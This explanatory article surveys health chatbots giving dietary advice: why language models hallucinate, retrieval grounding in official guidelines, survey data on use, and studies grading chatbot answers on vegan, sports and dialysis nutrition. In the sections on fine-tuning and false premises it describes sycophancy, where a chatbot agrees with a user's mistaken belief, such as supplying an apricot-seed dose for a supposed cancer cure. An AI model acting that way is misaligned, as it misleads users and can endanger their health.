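# Health chatbots and dietary advice: grounding in official guidelines, correcting misconceptions and personalising

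## What a dietary chatbot is and what it is asked to do

A dietary chatbot is a computer program that answers questions about food and eating in ordinary language. Hospitals, governments, companies and research groups have built some solely for this purpose, but most people take their questions to a general chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. In a survey reported in March by HLTH (2026), an organiser of health-industry conferences, 74% of users had turned to general chatbots and 5% to a chatbot from a care provider.

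People ask dietary chatbots for different kinds of help. One person wants a number, such as the daily limit for salt. Another wants to act on a claim they saw on social media, and a third needs a week of meals that suit diabetes and a small budget. Researchers have spent several years testing how reliable the answers are. One proposed way to improve them that has drawn particular attention is to have the chatbot look up official dietary advice and write its answer from that.

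### Why a fluent answer can be false

Current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes the two stages of building one. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and so picks up a great deal of knowledge, along with the errors in that text, up to a fixed cutoff date. Developers then fine-tune it, typically with people's feedback on its answers, to make it helpful and good at following instructions. One side effect of fine-tuning that matters for dietary advice is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

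The model never has to check a sentence against the world during this process, so it sometimes produces a hallucination, a plausible but false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it had the answer. Three attempts in May 2025 produced three different dates, all wrong.

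Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, they argue, but birthdays do not, so a model can get a birthday right only if the training text contained it, preferably many times. Right after pre-training, a model's error rate on such facts should be at least the share of them that appeared only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. In nutrition, the advice to eat vegetables appears on countless pages, but the vitamin K content of a regional dish may appear on only one or two. A chatbot can therefore give excellent general advice and still be wrong, in the same confident tone, about the detail that matters to someone taking the blood thinner warfarin.

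Later training should remove these errors, but it does so only to some extent. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute the remaining errors to the way developers score their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, where the chatbot declines to answer or sends the user to a professional. A model that has the right answer to 70 of 100 questions and a one-in-three chance on each of the others scores 70 if it abstains on those 30. If it guesses, it scores about 80 but gives about 20 wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score only about 60. In September 2025 OpenAI, where most of this research group worked, said in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that its then new GPT-5 had significantly fewer hallucinations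 but that they still occurred.

Grounding is an attempt to avoid the problem by having the chatbot answer from identified documents as well as from its training. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a curated set of documents, the knowledge base, for passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In *Large language models in clinical nutrition*, a review for nutrition specialists, Belkhouribchia and Pen (2025) value RAG because the documents can be newer than the model's training and the answer can include citations that readers can check. One 2024 study in their review used Llama 2 to extract malnutrition risk factors from health records. Retrieval improved the results, but the model still made things up where the record lacked the answer or only implied it.

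### Official guidelines, professional guidelines and advice to one patient

Such a system often looks up dietary guidelines, a government's published advice on what its population should eat. The Johns Hopkins Center for Livable Future's *Opinions of the Upcoming Dietary Guidelines* (2025) explains that the United States guidelines shape federal meal programmes and guide health professionals. The Department of Agriculture and the Department of Health and Human Services issue a revised edition every five years. Because of this timetable, a model with a training cutoff in 2025 has learned from the previous edition but not from the one issued in January 2026, whose content is disputed.

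Professional guidelines come from medical or dietetic societies rather than governments, and often concern a particular disease or risk. They can differ from government guidelines on the same nutrient. For sodium, the part of salt that raises blood pressure, the US guidelines set a limit of 2,300 milligrams a day for the general adult population. The American Heart Association gives the same maximum but considers 1,500 ideal for most adults. A chatbot that gives either number is following a guideline, so a researcher marking the answer has to decide which guideline to use.

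A dietitian advising one patient starts from official guidelines and adjusts them to the case. Belkhouribchia and Pen say this decision draws on medical records, body measurements, laboratory results and current diet. *How To Use AI for Diet and Nutrition*, from the Florida hospital group Orlando Health, adds the patient's likes and dislikes. Someone with heart failure may need a tighter sodium limit than the general public, while someone whose blood sodium is too low may need advice that would be wrong for nearly everybody else. People seem to value this kind of attention. In the November 2025 Johns Hopkins survey, about half of American adults trusted their own doctor or healthcare provider most on what is healthy to eat.

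### Answering, correcting and advising

"How much sodium should an adult have in a day?" is a factual question. The answer is published, it is the same for most people, and anyone can check it. Chatbots did well on such questions early on. In a 2023 study that Belkhouribchia and Pen summarise, ChatGPT outperformed dietitians on five of eight common nutrition questions.

A user might ask a chatbot, "How many apricot seeds should I eat a day to prevent cancer?" *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* (Dupré, 2026) describes influencers promoting apricot seeds as a cancer cure. The seeds do not work, and they contain enough cyanide to be dangerous. The question has a false premise, a mistaken assumption built into it, so any number is a bad answer. The chatbot has to identify the assumption, contradict it and explain why, but sycophancy can lead it to go along with the user instead. A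 model may well answer "Do apricot seeds cure cancer?" correctly and still supply a dose when the user takes the cure for granted. Looking up official guidance may not help much either, because dietary guidelines mostly describe what to eat and contain little about current false claims.

Advice to one person is harder still, because much of the information that determines the answer is missing from the question. *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026), a New York Times article republished in The Star, opens with Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old American who had been vegan for decades and was irritated when her doctor recommended chicken and steak for protein. She liked a chatbot's suggestions and compared them to a cookbook made for her. But the right amount of protein for a woman of 76 depends on her kidneys, among other things, and a chatbot that doesn't ask about them makes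 an assumption about them. A vegan diet also needs a source of vitamin B12. A 2024 study cited in Belkhouribchia and Pen's review found that the meal plans ChatGPT and Google's Bard (the forerunner of Gemini) produced for ordinary and restricted diets were often inadequate and often short of B12, which a satisfied user may have no way of noticing.

Personal advice also involves hard constraints, which are rules that no answer may break. When another group tested ChatGPT in 2023 on menus for people with food allergies, it left out the allergen in most cases but made critical errors in others. Being right in most cases is not enough, because a person with a nut allergy needs every meal to be free of nuts.

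The BDA's *Can you trust AI for nutrition advice?*, from the professional body of British dietitians, makes much the same distinction. It finds AI helpful for basic questions and reminders of general principles, but urges caution where the user has a medical condition or where context matters. Users do not sort their questions this way. In a single message, someone with kidney disease may ask for a fact, assume that a myth is true and not mention their condition.

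### How many people ask, and where else they look

Surveys of American adults in late 2025 and 2026 found that about a quarter to a third have asked a chatbot about health. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) puts the share at 25%, based on a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025. West Health (2026) estimates that this is over 66 million people. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) gives 32% for the past year, the same as the share who use social media for health. In June 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported 34% of adults and 44% of those under 30. Some figures are much higher, such as the 62% in Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), but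 that question included voice assistants such as Siri.

There are fewer figures on diet. None of the eight reasons that Kikuchi and colleagues offered their respondents concerns food. In the Gallup survey, 59% of those who had asked AI about health in the previous 30 days had asked about nutrition or exercise, the most common subject, and 58% had asked about physical symptoms. Those who asked about nutrition or exercise were at most about 15% of all adults, and some of them asked only about exercise.

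The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *New Survey Signals National Nutrition Crisis as Misinformation Outpaces Evidence-Based Care* (2026) covers diet alone. It reports that one in three of 1,000 American adults had used ChatGPT or another AI tool to make a nutrition or weight-loss plan. The figure deserves some caution, because only a quarter of adults told Gallup at about the same time that they had used AI for any health information. Perhaps many people do not think of a meal plan as health information, or perhaps the Academy's sample leaned towards AI users. The Academy also represents dietitians, and it published the figure to launch a campaign for their profession. Even if the true share is only half as large, tens of millions of Americans have asked a program for personal advice, which is the hardest of the three tasks.

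They do so without much trust in it. Among recent users surveyed by Gallup, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and only 4% trusted it strongly, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of it. Speed and price explain part of the appeal. Of all adults surveyed by Kikuchi and colleagues, 28% said they use chatbots to get health information quickly, and 22% because it costs little or nothing.

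A dietary chatbot often competes with social media influencers rather than dietitians. In the Academy's survey, 46% of adults had acted on nutrition advice from an influencer. In *Nutrition in the Influencer Era*, Shine and Minehan (2026) assessed a random sample of 1,000 posts from 37,364 public nutrition posts by 100 influencers with very large followings on Instagram and TikTok, all from March 2024 to March 2025. They classed 78.5% of the sample as misinformation. They could verify nutrition qualifications for only 24 of the 100 influencers, and 76 promoted supplements, according to Dupré's account of the paper. Posts relied on fear of "toxic" ingredients, absolute rules about what to eat, and the idea that health is a matter of personal virtue.

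The share depends on who is posting and how strictly the posts are marked. "Insufficient information" is one of the study's five themes, so the label appears to cover posts that left out too much as well as posts that were plainly false. *Bad influence* (2024), an earlier Australian audit from Deakin University, found inaccurate information in 45% of nearly 700 Instagram posts by influencers and brands with more than 100,000 followers. *#WhatIEatinaDay*, a study of TikTok, found that dietitians' posts were the most accurate of any group, but only 42% of them were completely accurate. None of these studies marked chatbots' answers in the same way, so 78.5% cannot serve as a benchmark for chatbots. The figure does suggest that many people who ask a chatbot a question start from a false premise.

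### How researchers judge the answers

The most common way to evaluate a dietary chatbot is to have experts rate its answers, for instance from 1 to 5 for accuracy and again for completeness. Good studies don't tell the raters which answers came from a chatbot and which from a dietitian. The ratings are still opinions, so researchers use two or more raters and report how closely the raters agree.

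Raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose two dietitians each pass 90 answers out of 100 and give the same verdict on 88. If each had passed 90% of answers at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a commonly used statistic, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. By the usual conventions, 0.33 is only fair. The dietitians agree on most of the good answers but mostly disagree about which ones are bad, and a safety test is meant to find the bad ones.

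Comparing answers with a guideline leaves less to opinion. The researcher breaks the guideline into separate points and counts how many an answer contains, omits or contradicts. The result is usually called guideline adherence, but some studies use that term for whether the answer cites the guideline. A chatbot can cite the American Heart Association and get its sodium limit wrong, or give the correct limit without a citation, so a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. Comparison with a guideline works much better for factual questions than for personal ones, where the best advice may deliberately depart from the guideline.

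Neither method shows whether anyone eats differently afterwards. To find that out, researchers need a trial that randomly assigns people to the chatbot or to something else, then measures what they eat, what they weigh or what their blood tests show. Trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date before the results appear. Belkhouribchia and Pen describe a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, that covered 19 trials with between 25 and 958 participants each. People who had a chatbot ate more fruit and vegetables and were more active, though most of the trials were of low quality. The meta-analysis dates from 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out, so it can include few trials, if any, of chatbots built on present-day language models.

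## How much language models know about nutrition on their own

A chatbot with no curated source answers from its training and, in some products, a web search. Grounding is only worthwhile if it improves on those answers, and the room for improvement depends on the kind of question. Since 2024, good models have answered about nine in ten multiple-choice nutrition questions correctly. Answers to ordinary questions that people ask in their own words are usually sound but may leave out the most important warning.

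### Examinations and questionnaires

Dietitian examinations are useful for testing language models because they come with an answer key and a pass mark. In *An AI Dietitian for Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus Management*, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 200 questions from the Chinese examination. ChatGPT answered 60.5% correctly and GPT-4 74.5%, and most of the mistakes were factual errors.

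Nagamori, Kosai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, tested chatbots on 188 questions from Japan's 2023 national examination, where candidates normally need 60% to pass. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 42.8%. Microsoft's Bing, which ran on GPT-4 and offered three styles of answer, scored between 43.3% and 66.2%. Answers also varied between sessions. When Nagamori and colleagues asked each chatbot 30 of the questions ten times, the highest scorer got only about 10% of them right every time. Telling ChatGPT that it was an experienced dietitian made no difference. Supplying the correct answers with short explanations beforehand raised its score only to 53.5%, so a model of that age could still answer wrongly when given the right information.

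Scores were much higher about a year later. Azimi, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and Consistency of LLMs in the Registered Dietitian Exam*, asked three models 1,050 practice questions for the American exam, five times each. With a plain prompt and no documents to consult, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 91.9%, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 90.8% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 90.0%. Each model gave almost the same answers every time.

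Even these figures understate how well the models did on nutrition itself. GPT-4o made about 85 mistakes per run, but about 56 of them were on the 421 questions about running a food service and managing nutrition programmes, which few members of the public would ask a chatbot about. It missed only about 29 of the 629 questions on dietetic principles and nutrition care, or less than 5%. It also did worse on harder questions. GPT-4o did best when Azimi and colleagues had it reason step by step several times and take the most common answer. With this method, it missed on average fewer than one of the 149 easy questions but about 24 of the 157 hardest.

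These appear to be the newest models with a published score on a dietitians' examination, and their developers have since replaced all three. The nearest evidence for 2026 is from pharmacy. *Near-Saturation Accuracy and Safety-Driven Refusals of Frontier Generative Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 on all 345 questions of a Japanese pharmacist licensing examination, some of which included images. They came close to full marks, with refusals on safety grounds counted as errors. A dietetics examination would probably no longer distinguish between the best models.

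The General Nutrition Knowledge Questionnaire is a less demanding test, designed to measure what ordinary people know. It awards up to 88 points in four parts: official dietary recommendations, food groups, healthy choices, and the links between diet, disease and weight. In *Comparative analysis of AI on human nutrition knowledge*, Bragazzi, Monica and colleagues (2025) gave it to four chatbots on 10 January 2024. ChatGPT-4 scored 82, ChatGPT-3.5 79, Microsoft's Copilot 78 and Google's Bard 70, and all four got the same scores when asked the same questions a week later. The human results came from a British study published in 2016, in which 96 students of nutrition or dietetics averaged 79.3, 89 students of English averaged 67.7, and people of all ages without a degree averaged 65.8.

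The free version of ChatGPT in early 2024 could recall about as much as a dietetics student. Bragazzi and colleagues also report no significant difference between the average scores of the chatbots and the dietetics students, but four chatbots are too few to settle that, since their average could plausibly be anywhere from 11 points worse to 7 points better. The questionnaire had also been public for years, so the models' training text may have contained it. The chatbots lost the largest share of points on food groups, where they averaged 30 out of 36.

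### Ordinary questions about vegetarian and vegan diets

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots with open-ended questions in *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*. They gathered 192 questions about vegetarian and vegan eating from search trends, health websites and forums, kept the 58 that could be answered with general nutrition guidance, and asked ten lay people to check that the wording sounded natural. In late May 2026 they typed each question once, with no further instructions, into the chatbots' web versions, producing 290 answers.

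They had written down beforehand what a safe and complete answer to each question should contain. Five raters with clinical nutrition training then marked every answer without knowing which chatbot had produced it. A majority decided whether an answer was safe, and the raters agreed well (kappa = 0.82).

| Chatbot | Answers rated safe | Median accuracy (1 to 5) | School grade needed to read the answers |
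|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek (V4-Pro) | 89.7% | 4.0 | 11.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 87.9% | 4.0 | 12.5 |
| Microsoft Copilot (Think Deeper mode) | 86.2% | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini (3.5 Flash) | 79.3% | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| Doubao (V3.7.2) | 75.9% | 3.0 | 13.3 |

The models do differ in accuracy, but the differences in their safety could be due to chance. Gemini's answers were the easiest to read but among the less accurate.

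The raters marked 47 of the 290 answers (16%) as potentially harmful. They counted any answer that left out an important warning or reassured a vulnerable person too much, so 16% is not the share of answers that would injure a reader. All 47 were answers to just 14 of the 58 questions. The raters marked about two-thirds of the five chatbots' 70 answers to those 14 questions, and none of their answers to the other 44.

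Those 14 questions covered topics such as sources of vitamin B12, iodine from seaweed, selenium from Brazil nuts, pregnancy, feeding infants, kidney disease, and numbness or tiredness after going vegan. Many of the failed answers contained correct information but were too vague. Brazil nuts do supply selenium, for instance, but the amount varies from nut to nut and too much is toxic, so the advice needs a limit. Numbness or tingling in a vegan may mean that a lack of B12 is damaging the nerves, so a chatbot that lists good fortified foods but doesn't mention seeing a doctor soon has given an accurate but unsafe answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend scoring safety and accuracy separately.

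The tests covered products rather than bare models. DeepSeek had its web search switched on, and the companies don't fully disclose what the other products do in the background. Each product had only one attempt at each question, so the results also don't show how often a second attempt would have included the missing warning.

### Chatbots and dietitians answering the same questions

Experts who compare written answers tend to prefer the chatbot's. In a 2023 study, eighteen dietitians and nine subject experts marked answers to eight common nutrition questions, and ChatGPT outscored dietitians on five. According to Bragazzi and colleagues, the dietitians' answers did not beat ChatGPT's average on any of the eight.

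A more recent comparison found a much larger gap. *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses* (Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson, 2026) took 100 questions that registered dietitians had answered on public websites and put them to GPT-4o in September 2024. Practising dietitians rated the chatbot's answers 4.48 out of 5 for quality and 4.62 for empathy, compared with 2.56 and 3.21 for the original answers. They considered 96% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 3% of the dietitians'.

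It is hard to believe that 97% of answers by qualified dietitians fall short of "good", and the study's design offers another explanation. Four of the eight raters read only chatbot answers and the other four only human ones, so a stricter second group would by itself have widened the gap. The dietitians had also written for a lay audience on public forums, without expecting to be graded. The quality rating combined accuracy with clarity and usefulness, and nobody recorded factual errors, so a fluent answer with a mistake could score well. The study is good evidence that dietitians find GPT-4o's answers convincing, but only weak evidence that those answers are more accurate than a dietitian's.

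The models' advantage in empathy looks more reliable. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts* (2026), four clinical dietitians rated weight-management feedback from models and human experts, and even the old GPT-3.5 scored higher than the humans on empathy. Whether this helps the user depends on the question, because a reassuring tone can make a warning sign seem less urgent, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

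The one advantage of human answers in the comparison by Ayres and colleagues was simpler vocabulary. Both kinds of answer still required about a tenth-grade reading level, above the sixth to eighth grade that American health agencies recommend for public material.

### Quantities, cautions and references

Chatbots are weakest on questions that need an exact figure, which training text rarely contains. *Digital Nutrition Care Ecosystem* (2026) warns that chatbots give precise values even when they have only inferred the serving size, ingredients or cooking method. Users cannot tell from the answer whether a value was inferred this way or copied from a label.

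Some reports of good accuracy rest on generous margins. Bragazzi and colleagues cite a study as showing high accuracy because 97% of ChatGPT's energy estimates came within 40% of US government data. By that standard, any estimate from 300 to 700 calories would be accurate for a 500-calorie lunch. In *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (2026), which used a 10% margin, the best of four chatbots stated the calories of its own meal plans correctly 42% of the time, and accuracy was lower for minerals than for calories and protein. *Generative artificial intelligence and large language models in sports medicine* (2026), a review of earlier studies, describes a similar pattern in advice to athletes, with models doing better on the main nutrients and fluids than on vitamin and mineral supplements.

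Some apparent errors in figures are debatable. In *Can artificial intelligence manage malnutrition?* (2026), ChatGPT put malnutrition among older people living in the community at 1 to 10%, and the researchers marked this down against a worldwide figure of 18.6%. But the worldwide figure may cover a wider group, including people in hospitals and care homes. Their criticism that ChatGPT did not adjust calorie and protein needs to the person's weight and disease is stronger. As with the missing warnings about Brazil nuts, ChatGPT made a general statement and left out the condition that limits it.

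References are a third weak point. Zhou and colleagues checked answers against four basic standards for online medical information: authorship, sources, disclosure of interests and dates. The median answer met one of the four for most chatbots and nearly two for Copilot. Solomon and Laye (2025), in *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots*, tested six chatbots in October 2024 and rated the evidence they cited as poor for all six when the questions were simple. The evidence improved when they asked for numbered references to published research, which hardly any ordinary user does.

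### Why a high quiz score says little about an open question

Multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model will raise the right subject, because the question already names it. If the question is which of four foods is a reliable source of B12 for a vegan, the examiner has already decided that B12 matters. Someone who writes "I went vegan last year and I'm tired all the time, what should I eat?" names no nutrient, so the chatbot must bring up B12 and iron itself. It must also suggest a blood test, because tiredness has many causes.

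Solomon and Laye gave the same chatbots two tests in the same week. The first had 111 multiple-choice questions like those on the American certification examination for sports dietitians. In the second, they asked simple open questions, such as what the nutrition guidelines are for an endurance athlete in daily training, and checked the answers against 20 points from professional guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on the multiple-choice test with 89% but scored only 39% on the open questions, where GPT-4o scored over 70%. Even 39% overstates its performance, because Solomon and Laye converted a rating from 1 to 5 into a percentage, so an answer with none of the expected content would still have received 20%.

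They also tried a much longer prompt, which told the chatbot to act as a sports dietitian and answer thoroughly. For race day, it specifically asked for grams of carbohydrate before and during the marathon. Claude's score rose to about 60%, so much of the information missing from its first answer must already have been in the model. This helps users little, since someone who can write the longer prompt already has a fair idea of what a good answer contains. Among other things, the chatbots often left out the need to eat enough in total to cover the energy used in training, which athletes may not think to ask about.

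Liao, Chang and Lai (2024) found the same split with GPT-3.5 in *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT's Dietary Advice for College Students*. The model answered 27 of 32 questions (84%) correctly on a nutrition literacy test, against an average of 77% among Taiwanese students. The researchers then gave it student-written prompts about five everyday situations and asked 30 dietitians whether the answers met the learning goals for each. The share of ratings that said the answers fully met the goals ranged from under 8% to just under 40%, depending on the situation. The dietitians most often complained that the answers lacked thoroughness or rigour, which could mislead readers. One noticed that an answer about cutting down on processed food recommended ham as a source of protein. Another objected that the model had counted pumpkin as a vegetable, a verdict that can depend on the food classification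 used.

Part of the gap may come from the marking. An expert's checklist can easily contain more points than anyone would put in a short reply, so a dietitian might also have scored well below 100%. Neither Solomon and Laye nor Liao and colleagues tested this by marking dietitians' answers against the same list. The omissions that Zhou and colleagues found are harder to dismiss, because their raters also judged whether a missing point could lead to harm.

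Stronger models have not closed the gap in medicine generally. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* (2026) summarises a study in *Nature Medicine* in which Gemini answered 97.4% of American medical licensing questions correctly but scored 79.3% on open-ended health conversations. GPT did best on the conversations, with 88.0%. The two tests were scored differently, so their percentages can't be compared exactly, but there was clearly more room for improvement on the conversations.

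Open answers also take a lot of work to mark, and using another language model to mark them is risky. In *IndoNutriQA*, Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues (2026) built a set of 911 questions and answers from real clinical nutrition reports in Indonesian and compared a model's marking with that of three human experts. The model judged whether answers were factual and complete about as well as the experts did, but it was unreliable on safety and missed unsupported statements that they caught. General medical tests are not a substitute, because an answer can be medically safe in a broad sense and still give the wrong sodium target or portion, as *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* (2026) points out. Dependable marking of open answers therefore still requires several trained people to read every answer, which helps explain why Azimi and colleagues could use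 1,050 questions and Zhou and colleagues only 58.

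## Official dietary guidelines as a source for a chatbot

Chatbots often fail on open questions by leaving out a limit or a warning, so an obvious remedy is to give the model a text that includes them. Official dietary guidelines are the natural first choice because a government is responsible for the wording and anyone can read them. They fill some of the gaps. The current US edition lists vitamin B12, iron and iodine among the nutrients that vegans should monitor, which is relevant to several of the questions that the chatbots tested by Zhou and colleagues got wrong, but it does not mention Brazil nuts or selenium.

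### What official guidance contains

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and Department of Agriculture (USDA) released *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* on 7 January 2026. Four of its nine numbered pages cover food groups and limits, and another four cover particular ages and conditions.

For a 2,000-calorie diet, the goals include three servings of vegetables, two of fruit and three of dairy a day. The limits include 10% of calories from saturated fat and 10 grams of added sugar per meal. The advice for specific ages and conditions varies in precision. Breastfed babies should get 400 international units of vitamin D a day, but the passage on pregnancy lists iron, folate and iodine as priorities without giving amounts.

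Those amounts are in a separate set of tables, the reference intakes, which show how much of each nutrient people need by age and sex. In the United States, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, an independent advisory body, sets them. A chatbot that plans meals also needs a food composition table, which lists the nutrients in a given amount of each food. FactCheck.org's *Americans Don’t Need ‘Dramatically’ More Protein, Despite Officials’ Claims* (2026) lists 26 grams of protein in three ounces of chicken breast, 19 in three ounces of salmon, 18 in a cup of cooked lentils and 16 in two cups of milk. A chatbot could not work out the total of 79 grams from dietary guidelines.

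### Turning documents into a knowledge base

The first step is to choose which documents to store, and the official text is safer than someone else's account of it. The Washington Times (2026) mistakenly described the new protein range of 1.2 to 1.6 grams per kilogram of body weight as the "traditional recommendation" that the government was abandoning. A table in MSD Manuals' *Recommended Dietary Reference Intakes for Some Macronutrients* lists 0.8 grams for most adults and cites the 2025–2030 guidelines, which do not contain that figure.

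The government's summaries differ from the full text of the guidelines. The guidelines recommend no added sugar for children up to age ten, but an HHS fact sheet released the same day mentions only children four and under. The official website, USDA and HHS's *America's New Dietary Guidelines*, gives the protein target without the instruction to adjust it to individual calorie needs.

Software then splits each document into passages, and a careless split can cause serious errors. On page 5 of the guidelines, the sodium limit for adults appears above a list of lower limits for children. If the split separates the list from its heading, one passage may contain little more than "Ages 4–8: less than 1,500 mg per day". Because that is also the American Heart Association's ideal for most adults, a model could easily apply the child's limit to an adult, and the answer would seem plausible.

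Splitting the guidelines into passages can also separate advice from its exceptions. The protein goal is on page 2, but the advice for people with a chronic disease, to ask a health professional whether to adapt the guidelines, is on page 9. A search for "how much protein" may well find only page 2. The developer can prevent this by attaching the exception to every passage that contains a number.

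Each passage needs a record of where it came from. The country and date let the software leave out foreign or superseded advice, the intended population helps it avoid giving an adult a toddler's limit, and the page number lets the reader check the answer. It also helps to record whether a number is a minimum, a goal or an upper limit, since these can look the same outside their original documents.

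### Where the source itself falls short

The guidelines are written for a population rather than for one patient, and good curation cannot add what they leave out. They say that people with "certain chronic diseases" may do better on a lower-carbohydrate diet but do not name the diseases. They advise these readers to work with a health professional, which is sensible but gives a chatbot little to pass on.

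The nine pages also contain nothing on popular false claims, such as those about raw milk, apricot seeds or detox diets. Worse, a search may find a passage that seems to support a false premise, though HHS and USDA did not write it to address that premise. If someone asks how much raw milk to drink for their health, the closest match is the goal of three servings of dairy a day, and nothing near it mentions pasteurisation. If someone who believes that seed oils are toxic asks about beef tallow, the search will find a line that lists tallow as a cooking option.

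Official guidelines differ. The World Health Organization recommends that adults have less than 2,000 milligrams of sodium a day, while the British limit of 6 grams of salt a day is equivalent to about 2,400 milligrams of sodium. Potatoes count as a vegetable in the United States but do not count towards the five daily portions of fruit and vegetables in Britain. A chatbot that draws on guidance from several countries has to find out where the user lives, or at least say which country's advice it is giving.

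Guidance also changes, sometimes sharply. The comparison below draws on the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an American consumer group that opposes much of the new edition, and on Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*.

| Topic | 2020–2025 edition | 2025–2030 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Protein foods (2,000 calories) | 5.5 ounces a day | 9 to 12 ounces a day |
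| Added sugar | Under 10% of calories from age 2, or about 50 g a day on 2,000 calories | None recommended; at most 10 g in a meal |
| Alcohol | At most two drinks a day for men and one for women | "Consume less", with no number |
| Dairy | Low-fat or fat-free | Full-fat, with no added sugar |
| Vegetables | Weekly amounts for each type, such as dark green | Three servings a day of any type |
| Saturated fat | Under 10% of calories | No more than 10% of calories |

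The alcohol row shows that a chatbot may give outdated advice even after the old edition is deleted. If the knowledge base contains both editions, the question "how many drinks a day are safe?" matches the old one better, because only the old one has a number. If it contains only the new edition, the search finds no number, and the model may supply "two for men, one for women" from its training and present it as current advice.

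### Two protein figures for one adult

Protein is the clearest case of two official numbers for what looks like the same question. The long-standing reference intake for adults is 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight a day. The new guidelines set a goal of 1.2 to 1.6 grams. For an adult of 70 kilograms:

- reference intake: 0.8 × 70 = 56 grams a day
- guideline goal: 1.2 × 70 = 84 grams, up to 1.6 × 70 = 112 grams a day

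Both figures are in force, the first as a minimum and the second as a goal, though many accounts treat the second as a replacement for the first. Wayne Campbell, a nutrition researcher at Purdue University, told FactCheck.org that the reference intake is an amount people should not fall below, and was never a target. It prevents deficiency in the vast majority of healthy people. The National Academies still maintain it, and Ann Yaktine, who directs their Food and Nutrition Board, said it would remain until they finish a review that has no date yet. Earlier editions of the guidelines gave no figure per kilogram. Oklahoma State University Extension's *The New Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, a fact sheet for the public, presents the two figures side by side as a minimum and a goal.

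If the 70-kilogram adult asks a chatbot how much protein to eat, and its knowledge base holds only the older documents, it would answer 56 grams. That is correct as a minimum, but it is not what the US government currently recommends. A chatbot could also confuse the weight of protein foods with the weight of protein. The 5.5 ounces in the 2020 edition refer to foods such as meat, eggs or nuts, but CSPI's summary shortens this to "5.5 ounces of protein". A chatbot that took this literally would answer 156 grams, nearly three times the reference intake.

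If the knowledge base holds both figures without labels, the answer depends on which passage the search ranks first, so one wording of a question could produce 56 grams and another 84 to 112 grams. The model might also merge them into "0.8 to 1.6 grams per kilogram", a range that neither body has published. According to a 2018 study that FactCheck.org cites, older American men average about 1.0 gram per kilogram, or 70 grams for someone of this weight, which is above the minimum and below the goal. A chatbot that had only the new edition's goal could leave such a man believing that he was deficient.

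A good reply would say that 56 grams of protein is the minimum for nearly all healthy adults, that the January 2026 US guidelines set a goal of 84 to 112 grams, that experts disagree about whether everyone needs that much, and that anyone with kidney disease should ask a doctor first. The model can get the first two points from the labelled passages, but the developer has to add the last two, which are not in the protein passage of either document.

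### The dispute over the 2025–2030 edition

Experts disagree about the new goal partly because of how the government arrived at it. Normally, a committee of outside scientists reviews the evidence in public, and HHS and USDA draw on its report to write the guidelines. For this edition, a committee of 20 spent about two years on the report. The government set aside much of that report and commissioned nine reviewers to write new reviews, which it published as *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*.

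The government argues that the old approach failed, since about 72% of American adults carry excess weight and earlier editions did not stop the rise. It objects that those editions leaned on observational studies, which follow people who chose their own diets. People who eat as advised also tend to look after themselves in other ways, so benefits that seem to come from the diet may have other causes. The government also argues that the committee judged the science through a "health equity lens" when it should have established the best diet first and dealt with access and cost afterwards. It says its own reviews followed set protocols and that each had two outside peer reviewers.

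Parts of the guidelines have support outside the administration. HHS's *WTAS* (2026), a government collection of favourable comments, quotes the cardiologist Dariush Mozaffarian of Tufts University calling the advice against highly processed food "a ground-shaking change". Since HHS picked the comments, they don't show what most experts think. But critics of the guidelines such as Frank Hu, who chairs Harvard's nutrition department, also welcome the stricter advice on added sugar and refined grains.

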